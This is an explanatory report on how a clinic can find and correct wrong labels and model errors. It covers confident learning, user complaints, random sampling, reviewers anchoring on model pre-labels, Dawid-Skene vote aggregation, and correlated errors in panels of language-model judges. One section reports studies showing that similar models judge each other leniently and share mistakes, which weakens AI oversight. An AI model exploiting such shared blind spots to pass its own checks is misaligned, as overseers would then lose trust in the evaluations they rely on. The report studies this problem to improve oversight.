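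Larson and Leach explain that nobody had defined the categories when the dataset was made, so the same mistakes recurred throughout and the models learned them. They wrote the definitions themselves and concede that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. But a few disputable memos could hardly explain such a low detection rate. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also reports that confident learning keeps false alarms down but misses many errors as a result.

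Confident learning did better on the images tested in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026). In one dataset, 41.3% of the labels were wrong and the method flagged 34.7%. It ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one about 92% of the time. A clinic can't tell in advance whether the method will perform on its own labels as it did on those images or as it did on the tobacco pages.

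Confident learning produces one list of suspected label errors for people to check. *ActiveAED* (Weber and Plank, 2023) instead feeds people's decisions back into the detector. The detector ranks each label by how much higher a model scored some other label during training, since models tend to learn correct labels earlier. An annotator checks the top 50 and fixes the wrong ones. The detector then retrains on the partly corrected data and produces a new ranking, and the cycle repeats up to 40 times.

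Weber and Plank scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 if every wrong label ranks above every right one. Their method beat three earlier detectors on seven of eight language datasets, by up to six points. They had also improved the detector, so feedback accounts for only part of that gain. Adding feedback alone raised the score from 80.3 to 86.6 on a set of flight queries, but only from 52.9 to 53.0 on a set of film reviews. The feedback came from a simulated annotator that was always right. A real annotator who confirmed a wrong label would cause the detector to rank similar wrong labels lower.

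Newer work often selects items for review with a large language model that has not trained on the suspect labels, so it is less likely to have learned their mistakes. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. In one of them, 42.5% of the translations were wrong. A language model judged each translation, and people reviewed the ones it rejected. Brunello and colleagues report that people needed to review fewer than 20% of the items to make 90% of the dataset correct, compared with over 76% without the model's guidance.

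Good selection can explain only part of the gain. The dataset started out 57.5% correct, so a perfect review of 20% of it would have raised that to at most 77.5%. The rest must come from new translations proposed by the language model. So some of the reduction in human work comes from accepting the model's corrections without review, which is riskier than using the model to choose what people read.

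*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used a similar filter to cut 1,749 fact-checking items to 344 for people to examine, starting from those where a model's verdict differed from the human label. Such filters miss any wrong label that the model would also have chosen, and rechecking only the disputed labels can bias later measurements in the model's favour.

### Complaints from users

Complaints take almost no effort to collect, and each one comes from somebody who saw the output and had a reason to care. But users can report only the errors they notice.

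Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the errors that users don't report. They took 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Three newer language models tagged each turn with signals, such as user frustration. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, then classified each conversation from a summary of its tags, by whether it had failed and whether the user had given any sign of the failure.

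| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (user gave no overt sign) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| **All failures** | **62,557** | **100%** |

In the most common pattern of invisible failure, the user simply left. In other cases, the user accepted a confident wrong answer, or received a plausible answer to a different request from the one they had in mind.

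The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. Potts and Sudhof read samples of conversations to develop their categories, but they judged the final labels by how well two models agreed. The models agreed on 94% of conversations when given only summaries (a kappa of 0.84) and on 86% when given the conversations themselves (0.62), so Potts and Sudhof used the summaries. But two models given the same short summary will agree more even if it leaves out what mattered in the conversation.

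Silence is also hard to interpret, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and never replied to the model. Some of those users may have left satisfied. In longer conversations, the share of failures that users didn't complain about dropped to 50%, so a developer who relied on complaints would still miss half of them.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original one-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging if the model that judged the answers can be trusted. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that means little because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

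Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. Patients are much less able to judge the clinic's model. If nobody phones the dizzy man, he may well conclude that a near-fall is nothing to worry about.

### Adding a random sample

A clinic could use all four signals and still not know how often the model is wrong on the messages that none of them selected. Suppose its nurses review 200 messages that the signals selected, leaving 800. The clinic draws a blind sample of 80 at random from the 800, and the nurses' labels show that the model was wrong on four. That suggests an error rate of 5%, or about 40 errors among the 800. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 12%, but a few more weeks of sampling would narrow the range.

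The clinic only knows about the 5% chance of error because it took the sample. At that rate, and with the original figures, each of the 80 reviews saves $0.75 on average and costs $1.50, so the sample fails the cost rule. But if the nurses had found 12 errors instead of four, the estimate would have been 15%, and reviewing all 800 would have been justified under the same rule.

On Larson and Leach's pages, a sample gave a far closer estimate of the share of wrong labels than confident learning, an automated method. In earlier work, they had sampled 1,000 training pages in each of 16 categories and estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong. The full review of the training pages later found 8.97%, counted the same way. For the test pages, confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, while the review found 11.8%. The sample estimate was slightly low, and Larson and Leach suspect that some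 mistakes only become apparent after someone has read a great many pages.

Random sampling is a slow way to find individual errors. At a 5% error rate, a nurse reads about 20 messages for each error she finds, so the clinic should keep its targeted review and add the sample to it. The errors in the sample can also improve the targeting. If three of the four errors involve dizzy patients on new tablets, a nurse can search the other 720 messages for the word "dizzy".

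## How seeing the model's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

Once the clinic has chosen which messages to check, it has to decide whether to show the nurse the text alone or with the model's pre-label beside it. Teams show pre-labels mainly to save time, since confirming a correct label takes one click. They also hope for fewer omissions and more consistent labels, because two nurses who start from the same suggestion have less to disagree about.

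The time saved by model suggestions varies a lot. *AnnoABSA* (2026) presents a tool for marking which features of a product or service a review praises or criticises. In a small test, suggestions from a language model cut the average time per text from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The paper also cites savings of 36% for labelling x-ray images and 73% for labelling propaganda in tweets. These figures don't show whether the faster labels were as accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators recorded what kinds of situation the words of a text describe, and the model's suggestions saved them little time. They accepted only 6.6% of the suggestions unchanged and rejected 19.7%, but they produced more annotations, and more varied ones, than without the suggestions.

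Some evidence suggests that a model can catch what people miss. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels on short texts for the language-learning app Duolingo. Annotators had tagged each text with what it reveals about its speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. For eight of the nine tags, annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they gave the tag, but they often missed around half of the texts that should have had it. A language model caught some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The annotators probably did better than this in their ordinary work, because Gao and colleagues deliberately picked many texts on which the model and the annotator disagreed, and had also rewritten the guidelines.

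Reviewers also tend to follow a suggestion when it is wrong. *Anchoring*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the influence of a suggestion people have already seen on their later judgement. It is harmless when the suggested label is right but otherwise defeats the purpose of the review.

In the week when the clinic's model mislabelled 60 of 1,000 messages, suppose that nurses working without pre-labels would have mislabelled 50, including three of the model's 60. Suppose also that nurses who saw the pre-labels would have kept every correct one but fixed only half of the wrong ones. The final labels would then be more accurate overall, with 30 wrong instead of 50. They would also be a much worse check on the model, because all 30 errors would be on messages it got wrong, where nurses without pre-labels would have made only three.

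### The same model with a higher score

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much seeing a model's answer shifts people's judgements towards it, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for pay) and over 7,000 annotations.

Schroeder and colleagues mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five workers read each excerpt and chose whichever of 20 tags applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal". A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or tags already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers then repeated the test of the list headed "Suggested tags"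 with a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

The groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79 seconds per New York excerpt, while the control group took 54. The added time may be due to an extra question that asked only the assisted workers to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted workers felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They failed about as many test questions as the control group, so the suggestions hadn't stopped them from understanding the basic task.

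For each excerpt, Schroeder and colleagues worked out what share of GPT-4's tags the workers had also chosen:

| Workers who had to choose the tag | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% in the bottom row is for the highlighted tags. The percentages cover only GPT-4's tags, so they don't measure how often five workers agreed overall, because workers could also agree on a tag that GPT-4 hadn't suggested. Telling workers that the tags came from AI did little to stop the tags from influencing them, as the majority still chose more than 80% of GPT-4's tags.

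The suggestions also distorted the measurement of the model. Researchers often score models by F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's positive labels that are right, with *recall*, the share of the true positives that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The clinic's model was right about 70 of its 100 flags and found 70 of the 100 urgent messages, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70.

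GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 across the 20 tags when the control group's majority labels served as the reference. Its F1 rose to 0.79 when the reference came from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, even though its tags were the same both times. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. On one tag, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

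The clinic could inflate its own figures if the nurses let half of the model's wrong labels stand. Then 15 false alarms would stay "urgent" and 15 missed messages would stay "not urgent". By those labels, 85 of the model's 100 flags would be right, and it would have found 85 of 100 urgent messages. Its F1 would rise from 0.70 to 0.85 and its accuracy from 94% to 97%.

Now suppose the developers test a new model on the same labels. It makes 40 errors, none of them on the 30 messages where the reference is wrong. Its correct answers on those 30 messages, which the old model got wrong, will also count as errors, so it will score 93% and the clinic would keep the old model even though it is worse.

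If five people follow the same wrong suggestion, their kappa goes up too, as it does when two nurses share a prejudice.

Seeing the model's answer can also change what people conclude when they use the labels to study the conversations. The control group's majority found only four excerpts in which the speaker had based health decisions on data, while the majority of those who saw GPT-4's list found 19. These two counts would give a health department quite different ideas about how to talk to people about vaccines.

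The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that people's labels move towards the suggestions they see, and that a model then scores higher against those labels without having improved. It doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Schroeder and colleagues compared them with the labels of unassisted crowd workers, who often disagreed with one another on a task with several plausible answers. The labels from GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better than either matched those workers' labels (an F1 of 0.62), so some of the suggestions may have been improvements.

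Schroeder and colleagues also note that crowd workers may be especially easy to sway. Nurses know much more about urgent messages than the workers knew about these conversations, and an urgent message is more likely to have one right label. The model's answer could well have less influence on reviewers in the clinic.

### What experts accept

An earlier experiment with experts gives that hope some support. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues had 18 clinicians annotate doctors' notes for about eight hours each. The clinicians marked every phrase that named a medical concept and matched it to one of over 400,000 entries in a vocabulary. This takes expertise because an abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

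When a clinician highlighted a phrase, the tool listed ten possible entries. For some common terms, it pre-filled the whole annotation, both the phrase and its entry. Levy and colleagues varied the quality of this help.

The clinicians usually noticed when a list didn't contain the right entry, and searched the vocabulary instead. But when the right entry was missing from a list where they would have expected to find it, they did worse and settled for a poor match. They still changed wrong entries in pre-filled annotations, but they were slightly more hesitant to fix a badly marked phrase and added fewer annotations of their own. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough. A clinician's earlier performance did not predict whether they would trust the tool too much.

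Pre-labels can help a reviewer catch something she would have missed, as at Duolingo, but she may also stop looking once she has dealt with everything the model marked. If the clinic's tool highlighted "dizzy" in the man's message, a nurse might confirm the dizziness and miss the near-fall mentioned two lines down.

More recent work with experts does not settle how large the problem is. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for judging whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results. For each of a series of standard questions, the tool shows passages from the trial report along with a language model's answer and explanation. Two experts used it on 276 trials of treatments for children. They kept 57.6% of the model's answers and replaced the rest. The model alone would have rated 101 trials as at high risk of bias, but the experts rated only 47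 that way.

The experts clearly weren't approving everything, but acceptance rates are a poor test of anchoring, because a reviewer should accept a correct suggestion and nobody knows what these experts would have answered without the model. Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answers may have swayed the experts, and that the study didn't measure whether the tool saved time or improved the assessments. As a sensible precaution, they left out all 276 trials when they compared language models, and used 245 others that experts had assessed by hand.

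None of these results shows experts working faster with pre-labels while staying just as accurate. To show that, a team would have to give the same items to two similar groups of experts, one with pre-labels and one without, and score both groups against a reference that the pre-labels hadn't influenced.

### Learning the model's bias

Anchoring affects the judgement of one item at a time. A nurse who works through thousands of messages with the model's labels beside them may also pick up the model's tendencies, and so judge the next message differently even before she sees its label. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested for this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

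Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it called 65% of new groups "more sad".

The model probably exaggerated the bias because the human answers it was trained on were right only 63% of the time. When a model can find little real pattern in its labels, it can still gain some accuracy by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the model on two other sets of labels with the same small tilt towards "more sad". Its bias stayed at three percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random.

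Another 50 people then gave their own answer for each group of faces, saw the biased model's answer, and could change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed. Other participants, who saw answers from people instead, switched in only 11% of disagreements.

People's first answers matter more because they gave them before seeing the model's answer for the same faces. Before working with the model, they called 49.9% of the groups "more sad". While working with it, they averaged 56.3%, and by the last 50 groups they had reached 61.4%. Anchoring on the model's answer for the same faces can't explain this rise, because people had learned the model's bias from earlier groups.

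People who worked with human answers didn't drift in this way. Part of the difference came from where people believed the answers came from. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the model's answers were a person's, they drifted less, to 55.3% by the end.

A second experiment found that people can also learn to judge more accurately from a model. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of a field of moving dots was heading right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their own estimates by only about two points on average. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Levy and colleagues' clinicians also misjudged how a model had affected them.

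It is hard to say how far this applies to a clinic. The participants were not experts, and they judged faces they had seen for half a second. A nurse can reread a message and draw on her training. But she may use the same model for months, whereas the participants had 300 trials. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts.

### Designs that might limit anchoring

Designers have several ideas for keeping a model's help while weakening its pull:

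| What the reviewer gets | Compared with other designs? |
|---|---|
| No label until she has made a first judgement | Yes, mostly with lay people |
| Two models' conflicting labels | No |
| The model's confidence, or alternative labels | No |
| Relevant evidence but no label | No |

Gao and colleagues chose the first design for Duolingo, citing Schroeder and colleagues' results as a reason. Annotators labelled each text on their own. A senior expert then reviewed some cases where the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues argue that this preserves independent judgement, but they did not compare it with showing the model's output first.

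Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared judging a case before seeing the model's answer with judging it afterwards. They modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a program used in Catalonia to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

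In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants made their own judgement before seeing the system's rating. The other half first saw the system's rating, which they could confirm or change, and then made their own judgement.

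In the third case, 66% of those who judged first got it right, against 37% of those who had already seen the system's wrong rating. Most of this large advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, against 34% of the other group at the same step, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright. Most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the system's rating.

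In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, people again judged more accurately when they hadn't yet seen a wrong rating. Agudo and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which judging first helped. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, though some still did.

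Reviewers who judge first are less accurate when the model is right. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 63% of the people who had seen the system's ratings judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't seen them yet. The clinic can get some of the benefits of both approaches by storing the nurse's first label to measure the model and her final label to decide whom to phone. If the tool overwrites the first label with the second, the clinic loses most of what it gained by making her judge first. Judging first also saves her little time, because she must read and decide on every message before she gets any help. The clinic may therefore want to hide the pre-label on only a random share of the messages.

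Showing two conflicting labels avoids giving the reviewer a single anchor. Yi's reviewers saw two models' transcriptions whenever these differed, but Yi didn't test whether this led to better choices than showing one transcription or none. Two versions of a misprinted name may help a reader work out the correct name, but a nurse who sees both "urgent" and "not urgent" learns only that the models disagree.

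Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the model's confidence or alternative ideas, but they didn't test either. Seeing a score of 0.35 might prompt a nurse to look twice at the dizzy man's message, but seeing 0.02 on a near-fall would probably make her more willing to accept the wrong label.

The tool could also highlight "nearly fell this morning" and leave the label to the nurse. ROBOTO2 shows evidence, but always with an answer, so we can't tell from its results how well evidence alone would work. Highlights can also mislead, because the model selects them. If it highlighted "started new tablets" instead, the nurse might take the message for a routine question. There is reason to worry about this, because the clinicians added fewer annotations of their own when their tool had pre-filled some.

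Hiding the model's output may not keep its bias out of the clinic's blind sample. If nurses can learn a model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, those who use the tool every day will label messages with that bias even when they see no pre-label. The clinic could ask nurses who have never worked with the model to label part of the sample. If these nurses agree with the model noticeably less often than the regular nurses do, the regular nurses may have learned its bias, though the new nurses may also be unfamiliar with how this clinic defines "urgent".

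## Combining several judgements by calculation

If three nurses label the same blind sample, the clinic's developers need to combine the three labels for each message into a single label to score the model against. They can simply count votes, or they can also estimate how far to trust each nurse.

### Majority vote

Suppose each nurse is right about 80% of the messages and their errors are independent, so one nurse's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when all three nurses are right or exactly two are:

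0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If five nurses judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the majority approaches certainty of being right as the group grows. If each voter is worse than chance, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows. For example, when three independent annotators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

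The improvement comes entirely from the nurses making mistakes on different messages. If they all made mistakes on the same messages, the majority would be right 80% of the time, however many nurses voted.

Most groups fall in between, even when their members have never met, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose three-quarters of the messages are easy and each nurse gets 95% of them right, while the rest are misleading and each nurse gets only 35% right. Each nurse is still 80% accurate overall. The majority of the three nurses is right about 99% of the easy messages and 28% of the misleading ones, or 81.5% overall. Adding two nurses therefore raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points instead of 9.6.

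Majority vote also gives every annotator equal weight. Suppose the clinic asks an experienced triage nurse, who is 95% accurate, and two trainees, who are each 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 82% of the time. The clinic would do better to use the nurse's judgement alone, but it would need to know which of the three is the most accurate.

### Weighing the votes

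Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) proposed a way to estimate how often each annotator makes errors. It dealt with patient records, where doctors' answers contain errors and nobody has the true answer to compare them with. The method treats the true label of each item as unknown and gives each annotator an error table, which lists how often that annotator gives each label when the true label is, for example, "urgent" and when it is "not urgent".

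If the tables are known, the rest is Bayes's rule. Take the dizzy man's message, and suppose the triage nurse marks it "urgent" while both trainees mark it "not urgent". Suppose too that each of them is equally accurate on both kinds of message. If the message is urgent, the nurse is right and both trainees are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is not urgent, she is wrong and they are right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. With even odds beforehand, the probability that the message is urgent is

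0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018) ≈ 0.89

so the triage nurse overrules the majority.

Starting from even odds overstates the chance that the message is urgent, because only one in ten of the clinic's messages is. Weighting the two cases by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.0152 for urgent and 0.0162 for not urgent, so the probability that the message is urgent drops to 48%. A developer who needs one label would now choose "not urgent". But the clinic should still phone the man, because it counts a missed urgent message as nine times as bad as a needless call, and so should phone whenever the probability is above 10%. The probability is therefore worth storing along with the label.

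An error table holds more information than an accuracy figure. If one message in ten is urgent, a cautious nurse who flags 95% of urgent messages but also 30% of routine ones is 72.5% accurate. A colleague who clicks "not urgent" every time without reading is 90% accurate. Weighting votes by accuracy would favour the colleague, even though his labels carry no information. In the Dawid–Skene calculation, his label multiplies the figures for "urgent" and "not urgent" by the same number, so it cancels out. The cautious nurse's "not urgent" counts for a lot, because she gives it to 70% of routine messages and only 5% of urgent ones. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude from cases like these that weighted voting is the wrong approach.

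A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much the tables can add. With three labels per item from a pool of five expert and seven mediocre annotators, majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. When annotators made different errors on the two classes, majority vote fell to 79.4% and Dawid–Skene to 88.1%. Voting weighted by reliability did no better than plain majority vote in either case. These conditions are close to ideal for Dawid–Skene, because simulated annotators share no training or habits unless the simulation is programmed to include them.

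### Estimating the error tables without an answer key

The clinic doesn't have the tables, or the true labels it would need to work them out. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess at the true labels, uses that guess to estimate the tables, then uses the tables to estimate the labels again, and repeats these two steps.

**Labels from tables.** For each item and each possible true label, multiply the share of items with that true label by each annotator's probability of giving the label he or she gave:

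P(truth is k) ∝ share(k) × table₁(k, label₁) × table₂(k, label₂) × …

Then scale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the calculation for the dizzy man's message.

**Tables from labels.** Treat those probabilities as fractions of an item and count:

tableⱼ(k, l) = (total P(truth is k) over items that annotator j labelled l) / (total P(truth is k) over all items that j labelled)

The new share(k) is the average of P(truth is k) over all items. If the probabilities of "urgent" add up to 100 across the whole sample and to 80 across the messages one nurse marked urgent, her table now records that she catches 80% of urgent messages.

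The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This is an instance of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

Suppose the triage nurse and two trainees label a very large set of messages as urgent or not urgent, and half of the messages are urgent. All three agree on 35% of the messages. The nurse disagrees with both trainees on 17%, and each trainee disagrees with the other two people on 24%. The calculation uses only these patterns of agreement. A natural first guess is that the majority is always right.

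| Pass | Nurse's estimated accuracy | Each trainee's | Chance that the nurse is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 76% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| 5 | 79% | 65% | 52% |
| Settled | 95% | 60% | 89% |

After the first pass, the nurse's estimated accuracy is only slightly higher than the trainees', because she is counted as wrong whenever they outvote her. But she agrees with each trainee more often than they agree with each other, which is more likely if she is the accurate one. By the fifth pass, her vote outweighs their combined votes. The estimates then take hundreds of passes to reach the true values, because trainees this inaccurate provide very little information.

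Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on a harder problem, deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They chose 45 words, most with about 1,000 sentences, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 crowd workers. For 42 of the words, 80% of the resulting labels had an estimated probability above 0.99. Each label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 in an earlier project, where usually one trained student labelled each sentence.

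The accuracy of those probabilities depends on the assumptions behind them. The students' labels consistently matched the crowd's most popular answer more often than they matched the Dawid–Skene answer. Passonneau and Carpenter still prefer the Dawid–Skene labels, partly because they found no sign that a trained student's label carried more information than a crowd worker's. They may be right, but they had no separate reference that could settle the question.

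### When agreement passes for skill

Multiplying in the first step is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If ten annotators who are each 60% accurate all choose the same label, the calculation gives that label a 98% probability, starting from even odds. If all ten learned everything they know from the same manual, the true probability may still be only 60%.

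Ignoring the dependence between annotators' errors can also change which label wins. Suppose one annotator, who is 80% accurate, says "urgent", and two who are 70% accurate say "not urgent". If all three err independently, the probability of "urgent" is 42%. If the pair always err together, their two votes count as one, and the probability rises to 63%. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a proof by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can reverse which label is best in this way, and notes that the common extensions of Dawid–Skene also assume independent errors.

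The error tables are distorted even more than the labels. Suppose two nurses from the same ward are 80% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, such as dismissing dizziness from new tablets. A third nurse, trained elsewhere, is 90% accurate and makes her own mistakes. The ward colleagues never disagree, which fits only error tables in which they are never wrong. The third nurse agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of messages. Dawid–Skene therefore estimates 100% accuracy for each of the ward colleagues and 74% for the best nurse, and rejects her answer whenever she catches their mistake, and more messages would only make the clinic more confident in these wrong estimates.

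Uneven difficulty causes a milder version of the same problem. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a set of texts in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, gives each item a score for how easy it is:

P(annotator is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1, so even a good annotator's vote gets little weight on a hard item. This weighting helps with messages that everybody has to guess at. It helps much less with messages that lead good annotators to the same wrong answer, because an item looks easy when annotators are unanimous.

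The method also needs many labels. A nurse who labels 100 of the clinic's messages sees about ten urgent ones. If she labels eight of those correctly, her true accuracy on urgent messages could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The range would be wider if it allowed for doubt about which ten were urgent.

With only two annotators, the labels can't determine the tables of error rates. Two people choosing between two labels can produce four combinations, whose frequencies give only three independent numbers. The method has to estimate five numbers (the share of urgent messages and two error rates for each person), so the missing information has to come from elsewhere. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applied Dawid–Skene to two language models classifying comments in program code, took its starting values from 400 comments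 that people had labelled.

### Panels of language models

Using several language models as annotators is much cheaper than hiring several nurses. But measurements show that even models from different companies share a great many errors, so they are less independent than they might seem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than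 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Two models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random guessing would predict. People who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same tempting option, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look as if they shared an error. Neither explains why pairs of more accurate models would match more often than pairs of weaker ones from the same leaderboard, unless most of the questions that strong models are still marked wrong on have a tempting wrong option or a mistaken answer key.

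Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the clinic ran two models that were each 90% accurate and both wrong on 5% of messages, they would agree on 90% of messages where independent models would agree on 82%, for a score of 0.44. (The full measure also uses the probability a model gives each option.)

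Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher similarity scores. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they don't seem to account for the trend. The data come from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues can't say what causes the convergence.

Shared errors matter whenever one model checks another, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, and underrated stronger ones by marking their correct answers wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger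 Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the reference label. Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

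independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected from nine independent judges | about 94% |
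| Majority of the nine models | 72.0% |
| Best single model | 71.8% |
| Dawid–Skene on the nine models | 70.7% |

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. A clinic that had its nurses review only the messages on which a panel of models disagreed would miss errors like these.

Some of the 28% that the panel got "wrong" may be a matter of interpretation, since people often disagreed about these sentences too. But Kohli found nearly the same number of independent votes, 2.0, when the panel compared chatbot answers, a task with more definite reference labels on which it was 92.7% accurate. People seem to judge more independently, as Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, though this estimate comes from pooled answers rather than from tracking individual annotators.

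The obvious remedies didn't help much. Taking only the best model from each company lowered the number of independent votes to 1.9, because the best models failed on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered the number of independent votes. Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by 0.8 points on one of the four sets of items and matched or trailed it on the other three.

Newer methods try to estimate the dependence instead of assuming there is none. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes terms for judges that tend to fail together, so that their agreement counts for less. Kohli tried the simpler method of choosing weights from the correlations between judges' errors. Even with reference labels to set the weights, this method helped on one set of items and did worse than majority vote on another. Estimating the dependence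 can stop a clinic from trusting a panel too much, but no weighting of the votes will recover the right label if all nine models misread a message.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found has continued, the models in newer panels will make fewer errors, but more of those errors will be the same across models.

### Four pathologists and a senior colleague

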